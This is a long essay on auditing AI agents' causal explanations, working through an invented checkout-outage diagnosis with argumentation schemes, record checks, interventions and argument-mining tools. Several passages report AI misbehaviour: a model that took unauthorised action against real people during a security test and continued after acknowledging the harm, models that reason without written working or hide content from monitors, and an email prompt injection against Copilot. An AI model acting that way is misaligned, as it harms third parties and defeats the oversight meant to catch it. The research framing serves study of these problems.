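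The most elaborate prompt told GPT-4 to write all three kinds of justification, ask itself one critical question about each, and keep those that passed. For causal justifications, the question was whether the effect had only one cause. In the loan setting, GPT-4 rejected 97% of its causal justifications, usually because other factors also mattered. The question was a poor one because most real effects have several causes, so it would eliminate true causal claims as readily as invented ones.

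That prompt also gave no information about the candidates except their names. With a simpler prompt that left out the same information, GPT-4 declined to choose in 74% of the hiring runs and 43% of the loan runs. When it had to fill in three justifications and examine each, it chose someone every time. Musi and Palmieri rate these explanations the best of the four sets, partly because they are more persuasive, and report hallucinations in only 6% of them. That figure excludes invented facts about candidates, which they put in a separate category because the prompt more or less asked for them. An auditor would have to count those facts, and would then find invention throughout the explanations that GPT-4 had questioned most carefully. Musi and Palmieri say their sample is too small to identify statistically significant trends.

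GPT-4 is now old, and later research has looked more closely at the skills that self-questioning requires. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected about 5,000 annotated questions and tested eleven models, for which writing useful questions was still difficult. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained models to reconstruct arguments and make the inferences in them explicit. Those models did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models without the training. Better questions should make an audit more probing, but they don't solve the problem of an agent basing its answers on its own explanation.

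### Who has to prove what

Some questions will have no available answer. The team may have deleted the traffic records, or the database may never have logged which service held each connection. The auditor still needs a verdict, and it will depend on who had the burden of proof.

Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, built a computational model of argument that handles this by turning critical questions into extra premises. The model has three kinds of premise, and they differ in what happens when someone challenges them:

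| Kind of premise | If nobody challenges it | If someone does | Example from the checkout case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The arguer must support it unless the other side accepts it. | The arguer must support it. | The pool filled after the release. |
| Presumption (an "assumption" in later versions) | It stands. | The arguer must support it. | The new version uses the orders database. |
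| Exception | The argument stands. | The questioner must show that the exception applies. | A sale brought in a rush of customers. |

These rules let a program apply Walton and Godden's distinction between probing an assumption and making an allegation. The program also records whether the parties have stated, questioned, accepted or rejected each statement, and a proof standard sets how strong the support for each statement must be.

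Under the rules, whether the link in the checkout diagnosis stands depends on which fact is missing from the records. The link is unsupported if nobody can establish whether the new version uses the orders database. But it stands if nobody can establish how many customers there were, because the critic hasn't proved that there was a rush.

The second of these results seems wrong for an audit. It would be reasonable in a dispute where each side has the time and motive to look for evidence, but the agent was already querying the system when it blamed the release, and could have checked customer traffic with one more query. It makes more sense to treat the absence of common rival causes, such as heavy traffic or a slow outside service, as an ordinary premise that the agent has to establish. Far-fetched possibilities can remain exceptions, since no diagnosis would pass if the agent had to disprove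 all of them. The team should decide which causes count as common before it sees the diagnosis.

### Rules for questioning an explainer

In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, written in late 2020, McBurney and Parsons consider how a machine could assess another system's explanation by questioning it, in what they call an explanation-question-response dialogue. The questioner may ask for clarification, bring out hidden assumptions, find out what else accepting the explanation would commit them to, look for inconsistencies, or dispute the explanation. McBurney and Parsons call the replies "responses" because a reply may not answer the question, or even be intended to.

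For software to hold such a dialogue, its designers have to specify which moves each side may make, what the moves mean, and what follows from them. For example, they could require the person affected by a decision to endorse the explanation before anyone acts on the decision. McBurney and Parsons outline these requirements but don't build or test a system.

They also ask what kind of dialogue an explanation belongs to. If the explainer wants the other side to accept the explanation, the dialogue is persuasion. If the questioner wants to learn something, it is closer to information-seeking, or to what they call a query dialogue, in which the questioner wants the arguments for a claim as well as the claim. An auditor needs a query dialogue, but a model trained on people's approval of its answers may be better practised at persuasion.

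McBurney and Parsons's main example is Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion. An engineer who takes an agent's word for something is using this scheme, with the agent as the supposed expert and its assertion as the reason to believe the claim. Walton poses six questions: how knowledgeable the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion rests on evidence. McBurney and Parsons add a seventh, whether the expert stands to gain if others believe the claim. They require a favorable answer to every question, so one failure is enough to reject the claim. This is stricter than Carneades, and it suits an agent's unsupported word. The reply about the refund handler fails the evidence question until someone sees the code.

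Sometimes the auditor also has to question the source behind an answer. McBurney and Parsons describe an epidemiologist whose advice on the size of indoor gatherings rests on a computer model. Anyone who wants to rely on the advice has to ask about the model, including whether its programmers documented and tested it properly. Similarly, an agent might support its diagnosis by citing monitoring software that ranked the release as the most likely cause. The auditor would need to know how the software ranks causes. If it simply favours recent changes, citing it repeats the timing argument and only makes it seem more authoritative.

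Dialogue rules can't guarantee honest answers. McBurney and Parsons cite a result by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge that a sufficiently clever software agent can always give an observer a false picture of its internal state. They add that faulty code can make an agent act against its stated goals without any intent to deceive.

The case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector who arrived in the United States in 1964, shows how hard it can be to judge a source by his answers alone. Nosenko claimed to have seen the KGB's files on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and said that the KGB had no part in the killing. He knew some KGB operations in detail but was ignorant of ordinary office procedures. The CIA questioned him for years, sometimes in solitary confinement, and its managers went back and forth on whether to believe him before officially accepting him in 1969. In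 2007 a former CIA officer who had worked on the case published a book arguing that he was a plant. The gaps in Nosenko's knowledge were compatible with either story, and more questioning didn't settle which was true. The same thing can happen with an AI agent, even one with no hidden purpose, if the questioner can't check its answers against anything else.

### What the written reasoning can add

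Auditors often can't see the original reasoning an agent wrote while it worked, which might help them get past its prepared defence. If the agent considered customer traffic before blaming the release, for example, that reasoning may mention it. In Henselmans and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries, which may not match the original.

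Even the full text may omit the step that matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

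One of these properties is the need to write things down to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Blaming the most recent release for a full connection pool takes far less thought than solving such problems. An agent could settle on the release without writing down why, and everything it then wrote would elaborate on a choice it had already made.

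Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models were poor at this, which they took as reassuring. By December, AISI's tests found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models had explicit instructions, the tests don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. They found that better pretraining increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control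 over what it writes.

The agent's reasoning is still worth reading, mainly for admissions. If the agent wrote that it had found no sign of a leak but that the release was the obvious suspect, the auditor can immediately mark the causal link as unsupported. A careful discussion of leaking connections is worth about as much to the auditor as a good defence. If the agent wrote that it had checked customer traffic, the auditor should look for the query in the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software records whether or not the agent mentions them.

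## Testing a causal link against records and by intervention

Some questions about the checkout diagnosis are much easier to answer than others. An engineer can take about a minute to look up when the pool began to fill, but rolling back a release during an outage takes longer and may cause new problems. It makes sense to start with the easy checks, because one of them may rule out a link before anyone attempts a harder one.

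### Five checks in order of cost

1. Time order: did the supposed cause begin before the effect?
2. Healthy baseline: does the suspicious reading differ from the same reading on an ordinary day?
3. Trace of the connection: is there a record of the step itself, such as a call from one service to the other?
4. Comparison with peers: did similar components that had the supposed cause also show the effect, and did those without it escape?
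5. Intervention: does the effect stop when someone undoes the cause, or return when someone replays it?

Lu and colleagues have a failure code for skipping each of the first four.

To check time order, the auditor needs to know when the effect began, which can be well before anyone noticed it. An alarm goes off only when a reading crosses a threshold, and by then a pool may have been filling for some time.

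Comparing readings with a baseline from a normal period helps avoid blaming a component that always looks bad. In one incident Lu and colleagues describe, a disk fault on a storage node slowed an online shop, but the agent blamed an advertising service with alarming readings. That service was chronically noisy, so a baseline would have given the agent much less reason to suspect it. The auditor also has to check that there are readings to compare. A flat line can mean that a program is healthy or that it has stopped reporting, and the agents that failed in Lu and colleagues' study often treated missing readings as a sign of health.

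A trace is usually the best evidence available without an intervention, because it bears on the connection between the supposed cause and effect, not just on whether each occurred. For example, a request trace can show that a checkout request spent most of its time waiting for a database connection. A missing trace counts against a causal link only if the system would have recorded the link had it existed, and many systems record only a sample of their requests.

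Comparing peers is useful when they differ in the supposed cause and little else. If a release has reached half of the servers, a leak it caused should appear only on that half. If the other servers show the same leak, the release probably isn't responsible. The comparison is less useful if the team released first to its busiest servers, because traffic would then differ too.

An intervention can separate a cause from something that accompanies it, but the result can have other explanations. Systems sometimes recover by themselves, so one recovery after a rollback could be a coincidence. A rollback also restarts the program, and a restart can free connections whichever version is running. An engineer who wants stronger evidence can restart the new version without changing it, or send the same requests to both versions in a test environment. Deliberately bringing the fault back for real customers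 is rarely worth it.

### Three verdicts

After the checks, each link gets one of three verdicts:

- **Supported**: there is evidence for the connection itself, that evidence would probably look different if the link were false, and nothing serious counts against it.
- **Unsupported**: there is no such evidence. The link may still be true.
- **Contradicted**: there is good evidence that the link, as the agent stated it, is false.

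The condition that the evidence would look different excludes facts that fit every explanation, such as the full pool. In Pollock's terms, only a rebutting defeater can justify "contradicted".

An audit should record why a link is unsupported. One more query may settle the matter if nobody has checked the records, but more queries of the same kind won't help if someone has checked and the records can't distinguish between the possible causes.

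The verdict describes the evidence the auditor found, which may be more than the agent had. So the auditor should record separately whether the agent had retrieved that evidence before making the claim. The agent's tool-call log will usually show this.

### What filled the orders pool

Suppose the team now collects these records for the checkout incident, which are constructed like the diagnosis itself:

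| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 13:54 | A report job starts. It takes 80 of the pool's 100 connections and keeps them until it ends. |
| 13:55 | The pool begins to fill. |
| 14:02 | The new version of the payment service goes out. |
| 14:04 | The pool is full. |
| 14:05 | Checkout slows. |
| 14:20 | An engineer rolls back the payment release, and nothing changes. |
| 14:40 | The report job ends. |
| 14:41 | Checkout's response time recovers. |

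Over the whole period, the payment service never connects to the orders database, and request traces show checkout waiting for a connection from the pool.

The time-order check weakens the link from the deployment to the full pool, because the pool began to fill seven minutes before the release. But the pool didn't become full until two minutes after the release, so a leak could in principle have taken the last few connections. The connection records rule this out and contradict the link, since a program can't leak connections that it never opens.

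If someone revises the diagnosis to fit the records, the auditor should list the revision as a new claim, separate from what the agent wrote. For example, the new software version might have made payments slow, and checkout might have held its own connections to the orders database while it waited for them. The connection records don't refute this claim, because it doesn't require the payment service to touch the database. But if it were true, the rollback should have brought some relief, and none came in the next twenty minutes. The report job also held 80 connections, which leaves little for slow payments to explain.

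The evidence supports the link from the full pool to the slow checkout. The pool filled first, the traces show requests waiting for it, and checkout recovered a minute after the job released its connections. The reverse explanation, that slow checkout filled the pool, fails because the pool had been filling for ten minutes before checkout slowed. However, the agent cited no request that waited for the pool. If its tool log shows that it never opened the traces, it was right about this link by luck.

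The report job is a better candidate for the cause, but this diagnosis has to pass the same checks. According to the records, the job started a minute before the pool began to fill, held 80 of the 100 connections, and ended a minute before checkout recovered. Its end acted as an unplanned intervention. This evidence supports a causal link from the job to the full pool, although the job filled the pool only in combination with the other programs that needed the remaining 20 connections. The records don't show why the job took so many, so an agent that added "because of a bug in the new report" would again be inventing a link.

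The rollback was the slowest check and the least necessary. By 14:06 an engineer could have listed the programs holding connections, seen that the report job held the most and the payment service held none, and considered stopping the job. Instead, customers waited until 14:41.

### Putting the checks into the agent

An agent could also run such checks before it reports. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard to test this. It leaves the diagnosing agent as it is and adds two components, both made of prompts and tools:

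- The Grounder works before the agent's first query. It gives the agent a profile of what the telemetry contains, so that the agent knows which kinds of evidence it could look at and writes queries that fit the data.
- The Verifier works at two points. Before the investigation it has the agent go through a self-audit aimed at evidence that agents tend to skip or misread. When the agent drafts its verdict, the Verifier makes it reconcile that verdict with the evidence it has gathered.

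Neither component is given the right answer. Lu and colleagues tested the same rules in fourteen combinations of framework, model and benchmark. The share of incidents in which the agent named the right service rose in all fourteen, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

Both ends of that range come from the benchmark with 57 incidents. The smallest gain, 3.5 points, is two more incidents. That could easily be chance in a single combination, but gains in all fourteen combinations are unlikely to be. The largest gain, 35.1 points, went to mABC, a framework that had named the right service in only 3.5% of incidents. A typical gain on this benchmark was 10.5 points.

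To separate the two components, Lu and colleagues ran ThinkDepth.ai five times on 400 incidents from an e-commerce system, using a model called Doubao:

| Setting | Named the right service | Rounds with a query | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | 14.1 | $0.09 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | 16.3 | $0.10 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | 19.2 | $0.17 |
| With both | 52.5% | 18.7 | $0.16 |

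The Grounder added 4.5 points and the Verifier 4.1, and together they added 9.0, so they seem to help with different incidents. The Grounder is much cheaper. The Verifier nearly doubled the cost, partly because the agent made more queries, which is a desirable effect of an audit meant to send the agent back to the evidence.

These gains are in naming the right service, which can improve without the links improving. On the 57 incidents, Edge F1 rose in eleven of twelve combinations, with a median increase of 0.10. Some of that increase would follow from the better answers alone. In the earlier study of 500 faults, the six frameworks scored between 0.10 and 0.35 higher on Edge F1 when they named the right service. At that rate, a gain of 10.5 points in accuracy would raise the average Edge F1 by at most about 0.04. This rough estimate combines two different benchmarks, but it suggests that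 DiagGuard improved the links as well as the answers.

Even with DiagGuard, many runs contained an untested link, though the share fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. Confusion between the calling and the called service didn't fall (11.8% before and 13.6% after, a difference that could be chance). Lu and colleagues suggest that DiagGuard helps agents collect evidence but doesn't fully correct how they interpret it. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent with built-in checks has done them, and should reread the direction of each call even where the agent did check.

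### Testing an account of a decision

The same approach also works on an agent's account of why it decided something. An auditor can't check that account against logs from the orders database, but can change what the model reads and see whether its decision changes.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) did this with two tasks. In the first, a model read 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors for each client. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages. For each decision, the model also named, in order, the three factors from a fixed list that had most influenced it.

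The researchers then tested the factors one at a time. To test necessity, they changed a single factor and left everything else alone. To test sufficiency, they kept that factor and removed or masked the others. They ran each altered input three times and calculated two scores:

> Necessity = runs in which the decision changed ÷ valid runs
>
> Sufficiency = runs in which the decision stayed the same ÷ valid runs

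A cause can be necessary without being sufficient. In the checkout incident, the report job was necessary to fill the pool, because the pool had room without it, but the job wasn't sufficient with only 80 connections.

Pawar and colleagues compared the scores with the models' own rankings, averaged over eight configurations (four of them are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning):

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
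|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor scored above the weakest named one, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor scored above the weakest named one, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated order matched the measured order exactly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. So the explanations contained information about the decisions, but in more than half of the advisor cases the model left out a factor that mattered more than one it named. The prompts look better partly because they had at most four risky passages, so the model had little to omit.

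The advisor figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A score based on three runs is coarse, and the highest score among fifteen unnamed factors will sometimes be high by luck. The three named factors had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 average for the three unnamed factors that the researchers had picked because they scored highest.

The factor that appears most often in a model's explanations can also differ from the one that most influences its output. In the prompt task, attempted jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) appeared in explanations more often than any other risk, but harmful requests had more influence on the rating. GPT-5.4 made fewer omissions with more reasoning. In the advisor task, the share of its responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at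 the highest reasoning level. Prompting models to imagine counterfactuals, or to criticise and revise their explanations, did not consistently improve results across models and tasks.

An auditor could use this method on the checkout agent. Suppose the agent says it blamed the payment release because that was the last change before the slowdown. The auditor can copy the records, move the payment release to the previous day, add another release at 14:02, and run the agent again on the copy. If the agent still blames the payment release, its explanation looks doubtful. The auditor would need several runs, including some with nothing changed, because an agent may investigate differently each time. Pawar and colleagues tested single decisions on synthetic inputs, so their results provide little evidence about investigations with fifty queries.

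### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

AISI used a replay to investigate a more serious case. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how models took unauthorised action against real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The most severe conduct came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. No real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5's reasoning included the claim that the people concerned were simulated and part of the test. This suggests that the model acted as it did because it was mistaken about who they were. Both the mistake and the conduct are on record, but the causal link between them still needs to be tested.

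Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the causal link by correcting the mistake. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the conduct and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue for up to fifty turns, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the person and the limits of the test.

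The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually stated that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the test. With all sixteen, it still continued in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the action, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

If missing information had caused the conduct, supplying it should have stopped the conduct, so the replay contradicts that version of the diagnosis. The conduct may still have depended on what the model treated as true while it worked. The researchers changed what the model had read and what it answered when asked, but they couldn't directly set what it treated as true, and in some replays it still called the person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion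 let it continue with the task.

Their evidence for this includes a set of inferences they judged clearly invalid, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the person was an AI because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. A bad diagnosis can similarly cite a real fact that doesn't support the causal link drawn from it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the deeper cause is training that favours completing tasks, but say their evidence for this is relatively indirect.

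The explicit ban stopped the conduct in 22 of 25 samples, but that doesn't show what started it, because a measure can stop something without having any connection with its cause. For example, restarting the orders database would probably have freed the pool, but that wouldn't mean the lack of a restart had filled it.

A model, unlike a server, may notice that it is being replayed. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Six of the seven remaining models frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they stated that continuing would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its better result may be partly due to greater awareness that it was being tested.

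### Judging a repair without running it

Replays take a lot of resources, so some researchers have a model predict the result of a replay instead. They usually do this to find the decisive error in an agent's failed run, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first have a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then picks out suspicious steps and traces how their effects spread. Finally, for each step that plausibly caused the failure, it judges whether the agent would have succeeded with a correct step in its place. In one of their examples, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked a film at step 16, and gave the wrong total at step 19, and the method correctly attributed the failure to step 16.

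In this procedure, the model proposes a corrected step and predicts its consequences, but nobody reruns the agent to check them. On a benchmark of 184 failed runs, the method found the exact step in 48.9 to 52.7% of cases, depending on the model, and outperformed seven other methods. On the longest runs (33 to 130 steps), the best figure fell to 17.2%.

In one experiment, Deng and colleagues removed the connections between steps from the material for the final judgement but kept the steps themselves. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Connections showing how errors spread can evidently help a model find the source, even though a model identified those connections and may have got some wrong.

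Two other methods make similar judgements. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and works back to possible sources. A model then proposes hypothetical repairs and rates whether each would resolve the complaint with few changes. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a link between two steps only if the cause came first, the effect would not have occurred without it, and the cause was enough to produce the effect. These conditions are demanding, but a model judges whether they hold, except for time order.

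Such a judgement helps an auditor choose which step to test. It shouldn't move a link to "supported", because "the run would have succeeded with this step corrected" is itself a causal claim without a record behind it. Deng and colleagues cite other methods, including REFLECT and CausalFlow, that change a step and replay the run or otherwise intervene on it. A result from a rerun deserves more weight than a judgement about what would have happened.

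### The records that have to exist

All of these checks depend on records that somebody decided to keep before the failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers should keep so that others can investigate harmful incidents involving agents. They recommend three groups of information: logs of everything that went into and came out of the agent's components, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of the tools it used. Combined with what the checkout case required, their recommendations give roughly this list:

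| Check | To test a claim about the system | To test a claim about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Start times of releases, jobs and pool changes | A timestamp on every input, tool call and output |
| Healthy baseline | Readings from ordinary days | Logs of earlier runs on similar tasks |
| Trace of the connection | Request traces, and the holder of each connection | Complete prompts, tool results and written reasoning |
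| Comparison with peers | Separate readings for each server and version | Several runs on the same input |
| Intervention | The old version, and a safe place to test | The same model version, settings, surrounding software and tool state |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet. An investigator who reruns an agent on a newer model is testing a different agent. A search or database query may also return different results a week later. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, and to give investigators secure access to the system when an incident is serious enough.

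They illustrate the problem of missing records with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. The public accounts establish what happened, and it is reasonable to infer that the filters failed to catch the instructions. But without the logs, outsiders can't determine whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Both explanations fit the public facts, but they would require different repairs.

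Complete logs contain private data and cost money to store, so companies delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping everything for a limited period and extending that period when an investigation begins. A team that plans to audit diagnoses should at least copy the agent's run and the telemetry it used into the incident file on the same day.

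### When nobody can intervene

An intervention is often impossible. The fault may have gone away, the provider may have withdrawn the model, or the test might endanger customers or patients. The auditor can still reach any of the three verdicts. Both verdicts on the checkout diagnosis would have stood without the rollback, because the connection records contradict the claim of a leak and the traces show the wait.

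Links with no trace, such as a claimed link between a price change and a fall in sales, are hard to test. The auditor can look for an accidental intervention, like the end of the report job. For example, one region may have received the new price a week late. Such accidents are weaker evidence than planned tests because something else may have changed at the same time. Several independent comparisons can still together support the link if each could have counted against it and the obvious rival causes have failed the same comparisons.

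If the only remaining evidence is timing and a believable mechanism, the verdict is "unsupported". The report to the engineer should give the two events as facts, state that nobody has established a connection between them, and name the record or test that would settle the question. In the checkout case, someone who had only the original diagnosis at 14:06 could have written: "The payment release preceded the slowdown. We have no evidence that it filled the pool. We should check which programs hold the connections before rolling back."

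## What argument mining can automate

An engineer can audit one diagnosis by hand, but a company whose agents write dozens a day would want software to do part of the work. Researchers in argument mining have built programs for several of the steps. Ideal versions would produce something like this from the checkout diagnosis:

| Task | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Finding components | "The deployment leaked connections" and "the pool was exhausted" are separate statements. |
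| Finding relations | The first statement supports the second. |
| Recognising schemes | The argument runs from an effect to its cause. |
| Recovering unstated warrants | Code that leaks connections will exhaust a pool. |
| Generating critical questions | Does the new version use the orders database? |

The right-hand column contains no evidence that anything leaked. Real programs also fall short of this ideal, and researchers have measured the shortfall mainly on essays, debates, online comments and written rules. None of the scores below comes from failure diagnoses, so they are only a rough guide to how well the programs would do in an audit.

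### Finding the statements

Systems that find argument components are usually tested on 402 persuasive student essays, which Stab and Gurevych annotated with their argument structure in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016). Cakar and Kristensson got the best result in *The Argument is the Explanation* (2026) by training GPT-4.1 on some of the essays to mark where each argumentative statement starts and ends. The model scored 94.44 out of 100 on the remaining essays, compared with 88.70 for the best earlier system tested the same way.

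That score is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each kind of label. Each word is labelled as beginning a statement, continuing it, ending it or lying outside any statement. Words in the middle of a statement are the easiest to label (0.97), and first words are harder (0.92). If a statement counts only when both of its boundaries are exactly right, the score falls to 86.97. By that standard, about one in eight of the statements the program marked was wrong, and it missed about one in seven of the real ones.

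An auditor also needs to know which statements are claims and which are data, but this program doesn't distinguish them. Cakar and Kristensson merged the two categories because the later stages of their pipeline treat all statements alike. The program also only copies passages from the text, so it can't record that a warrant is missing.

Performance on essays may not carry over to diagnoses. Cakar and Kristensson chose a large model partly because of work by Feger and colleagues (2025), whose title says that leading argument-mining models "Learn Datasets, Not Arguments". A student essay usually sets out its claims in separate sentences, but the checkout diagnosis puts a deployment, a leak, a full pool and a slowdown into one. A program trained on essays could return that sentence as a single statement, leaving the auditor to split it.

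### Finding the relations

Once a program has the statements, it can classify each pair by whether one supports the other, attacks it or is unrelated to it. Cakar and Kristensson tested this on about 290 short argumentative texts, and a trained GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.81. They describe current models as nearly as good as people at this kind of task but give no human score for comparison.

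Training on the task mattered more than the size of the model. A trained ModernBERT, a small open model with about 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.79, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.72 when given five examples instead of training. A team that wanted similar accuracy on diagnoses would probably have to label a few hundred of its own diagnoses. Artificially generated examples may not replace these, because the models Cakar and Kristensson trained on such examples learned the generator's quirks.

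The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. The program received statements with the correct boundaries already marked, so it couldn't inherit mistakes from the previous step. Suppose a program finds 86% of statements exactly and then recognises 80% of the support relations between correct statements. If the errors are independent, it gets both statements and the relation right in 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.80, or about 59% of cases. (A statement with a slightly wrong boundary may still be usable, so this is a pessimistic estimate.)

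The other difference, which could be more harmful, is that half of the pairs in the test had no relation, while in a real document nearly all pairs have none. A diagnosis with 20 statements and 25 real support relations has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, of which 355 are unrelated. GPT-4.1 wrongly reported a relation for 17.5% of the unrelated pairs in the test. At that rate it would report about 62 false relations along with 20 real ones, and only about a quarter of the arrows in its graph would be correct. The true share may well be higher, since statements far apart in a document are probably easier to recognise as unrelated, and the pipeline can skip distant pairs. But the program could still add many links that the agent never asserted, so someone has to check each arrow against the agent's text before auditing it.

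### Asserted support and real support

Even a perfect relation classifier would not detect an invented link. If an agent wrote the same checkout diagnosis after two incidents, it could be right that the release leaked connections in the first and wrong in the second, where the release never touched the database. The classifier reads only the text, so it would label the relation "support" both times. That label would be correct, because the agent offered the leak as the reason for the full pool, whether or not the leak happened. The difference between the incidents would be in the connection records.

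Cakar and Kristensson's pipeline also calculates which statements can stand together. It uses a formal system called bipolar assumption-based argumentation, in which statements support or attack one another. A set of statements is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set counterattacks anything that attacks it. A statement that nothing attacks passes this test easily. An invented link would therefore pass unless something else in the graph contradicted it, and an agent that has settled on one explanation seldom contradicts itself. When Cakar and Kristensson had a team of AI agents write a risk assessment, the graph had about one attack for every twelve supports, even though the agents were told to disagree where they saw fit.

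The researchers deal with this by having the user list known facts in a file. The program then looks for statements that those facts attack. In the demonstration, the researchers picked statements from the risk assessment and wrote facts that contradicted them, and the program found the conflicts. They call this automatic hallucination detection. The design is reasonable because the evidence comes from outside the agent, but the demonstration doesn't show how often the program misses a contradiction or reports a false one.

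In the checkout case, an engineer could add the fact that the payment service never connected to the orders database. The program might then mark the claim about the leak as contradicted, along with every statement that depends on it. This would save time in a forty-page incident report but almost none in a one-sentence diagnosis, because an engineer who already has that fact has found the invented link.

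Cakar and Kristensson argue that society can't inspect people's brains, so it decides whether to trust them by evaluating their arguments, and that it should treat AI models the same way. Their graph makes this easier by laying out each step for a reviewer. But people who evaluate an argument also check some of its claims, and the pipeline leaves most of that checking to whoever writes the file of facts.

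### Recognising schemes

Feng and Hirst (2011) made the first attempt to identify argumentation schemes automatically, using surface features of the text. Progress was slow at first. *Critical Questions Generation* reports that when Kondo and colleagues (2021) had the language model BERT choose among seven categories, it was right 27.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

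People find the task hard too. In the same work, two annotators tried to fit 60 arguments from political and radio debates into the schemes that earlier annotators had assigned to them. They gave up on nine because neither could see how the statements fitted the scheme. They did place a cause-to-effect argument by Donald Trump, that people were pouring into the United States and Americans were losing their jobs. He didn't say that the first caused the second, and the annotators had to supply the general rule connecting them.

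Programs have since become much better at recognising schemes, but *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) found that, in programs meant to detect fallacies, this skill can be mistaken for the more valuable skill of detecting them. Each fallacy is a misuse of a legitimate scheme. For example, a climate argument that cites a talk-show host is a fallacious appeal to authority, while the same argument citing a climatologist is sound. A good detector should flag only the first.

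Existing benchmarks hardly test this. They contain fallacies and supposedly sound texts, but when two annotators examined 183 of the supposedly sound texts, they found only three sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The annotators agreed on 86.3% of the texts, for a kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Most of the other texts were unrelated kinds of argument or not arguments at all. A program can therefore do well on these benchmarks by flagging every appeal to authority.

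Singh and colleagues had a language model write the missing arguments. For each fallacy in the benchmark, it wrote two arguments on the same topic, a sound one that used the same scheme and another that used a different scheme. A second model filtered the results. Three people then judged 72 of the same-scheme arguments and confirmed that 93% were sound.

| Detector | Wrongly flagged: benchmark's own sound texts | Wrongly flagged: sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme | Extra chance of receiving that fallacy's label when the scheme matches |
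|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the benchmark | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

The last column compares the two sets of new arguments. All four detectors were much more likely to mislabel a sound argument as a particular fallacy if it used the scheme behind that fallacy. When ModernBERT classified the arguments with a different scheme, it labelled 85.9% of them with the scheme they used and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to identify an argument's scheme, but not to tell whether the argument used it correctly.

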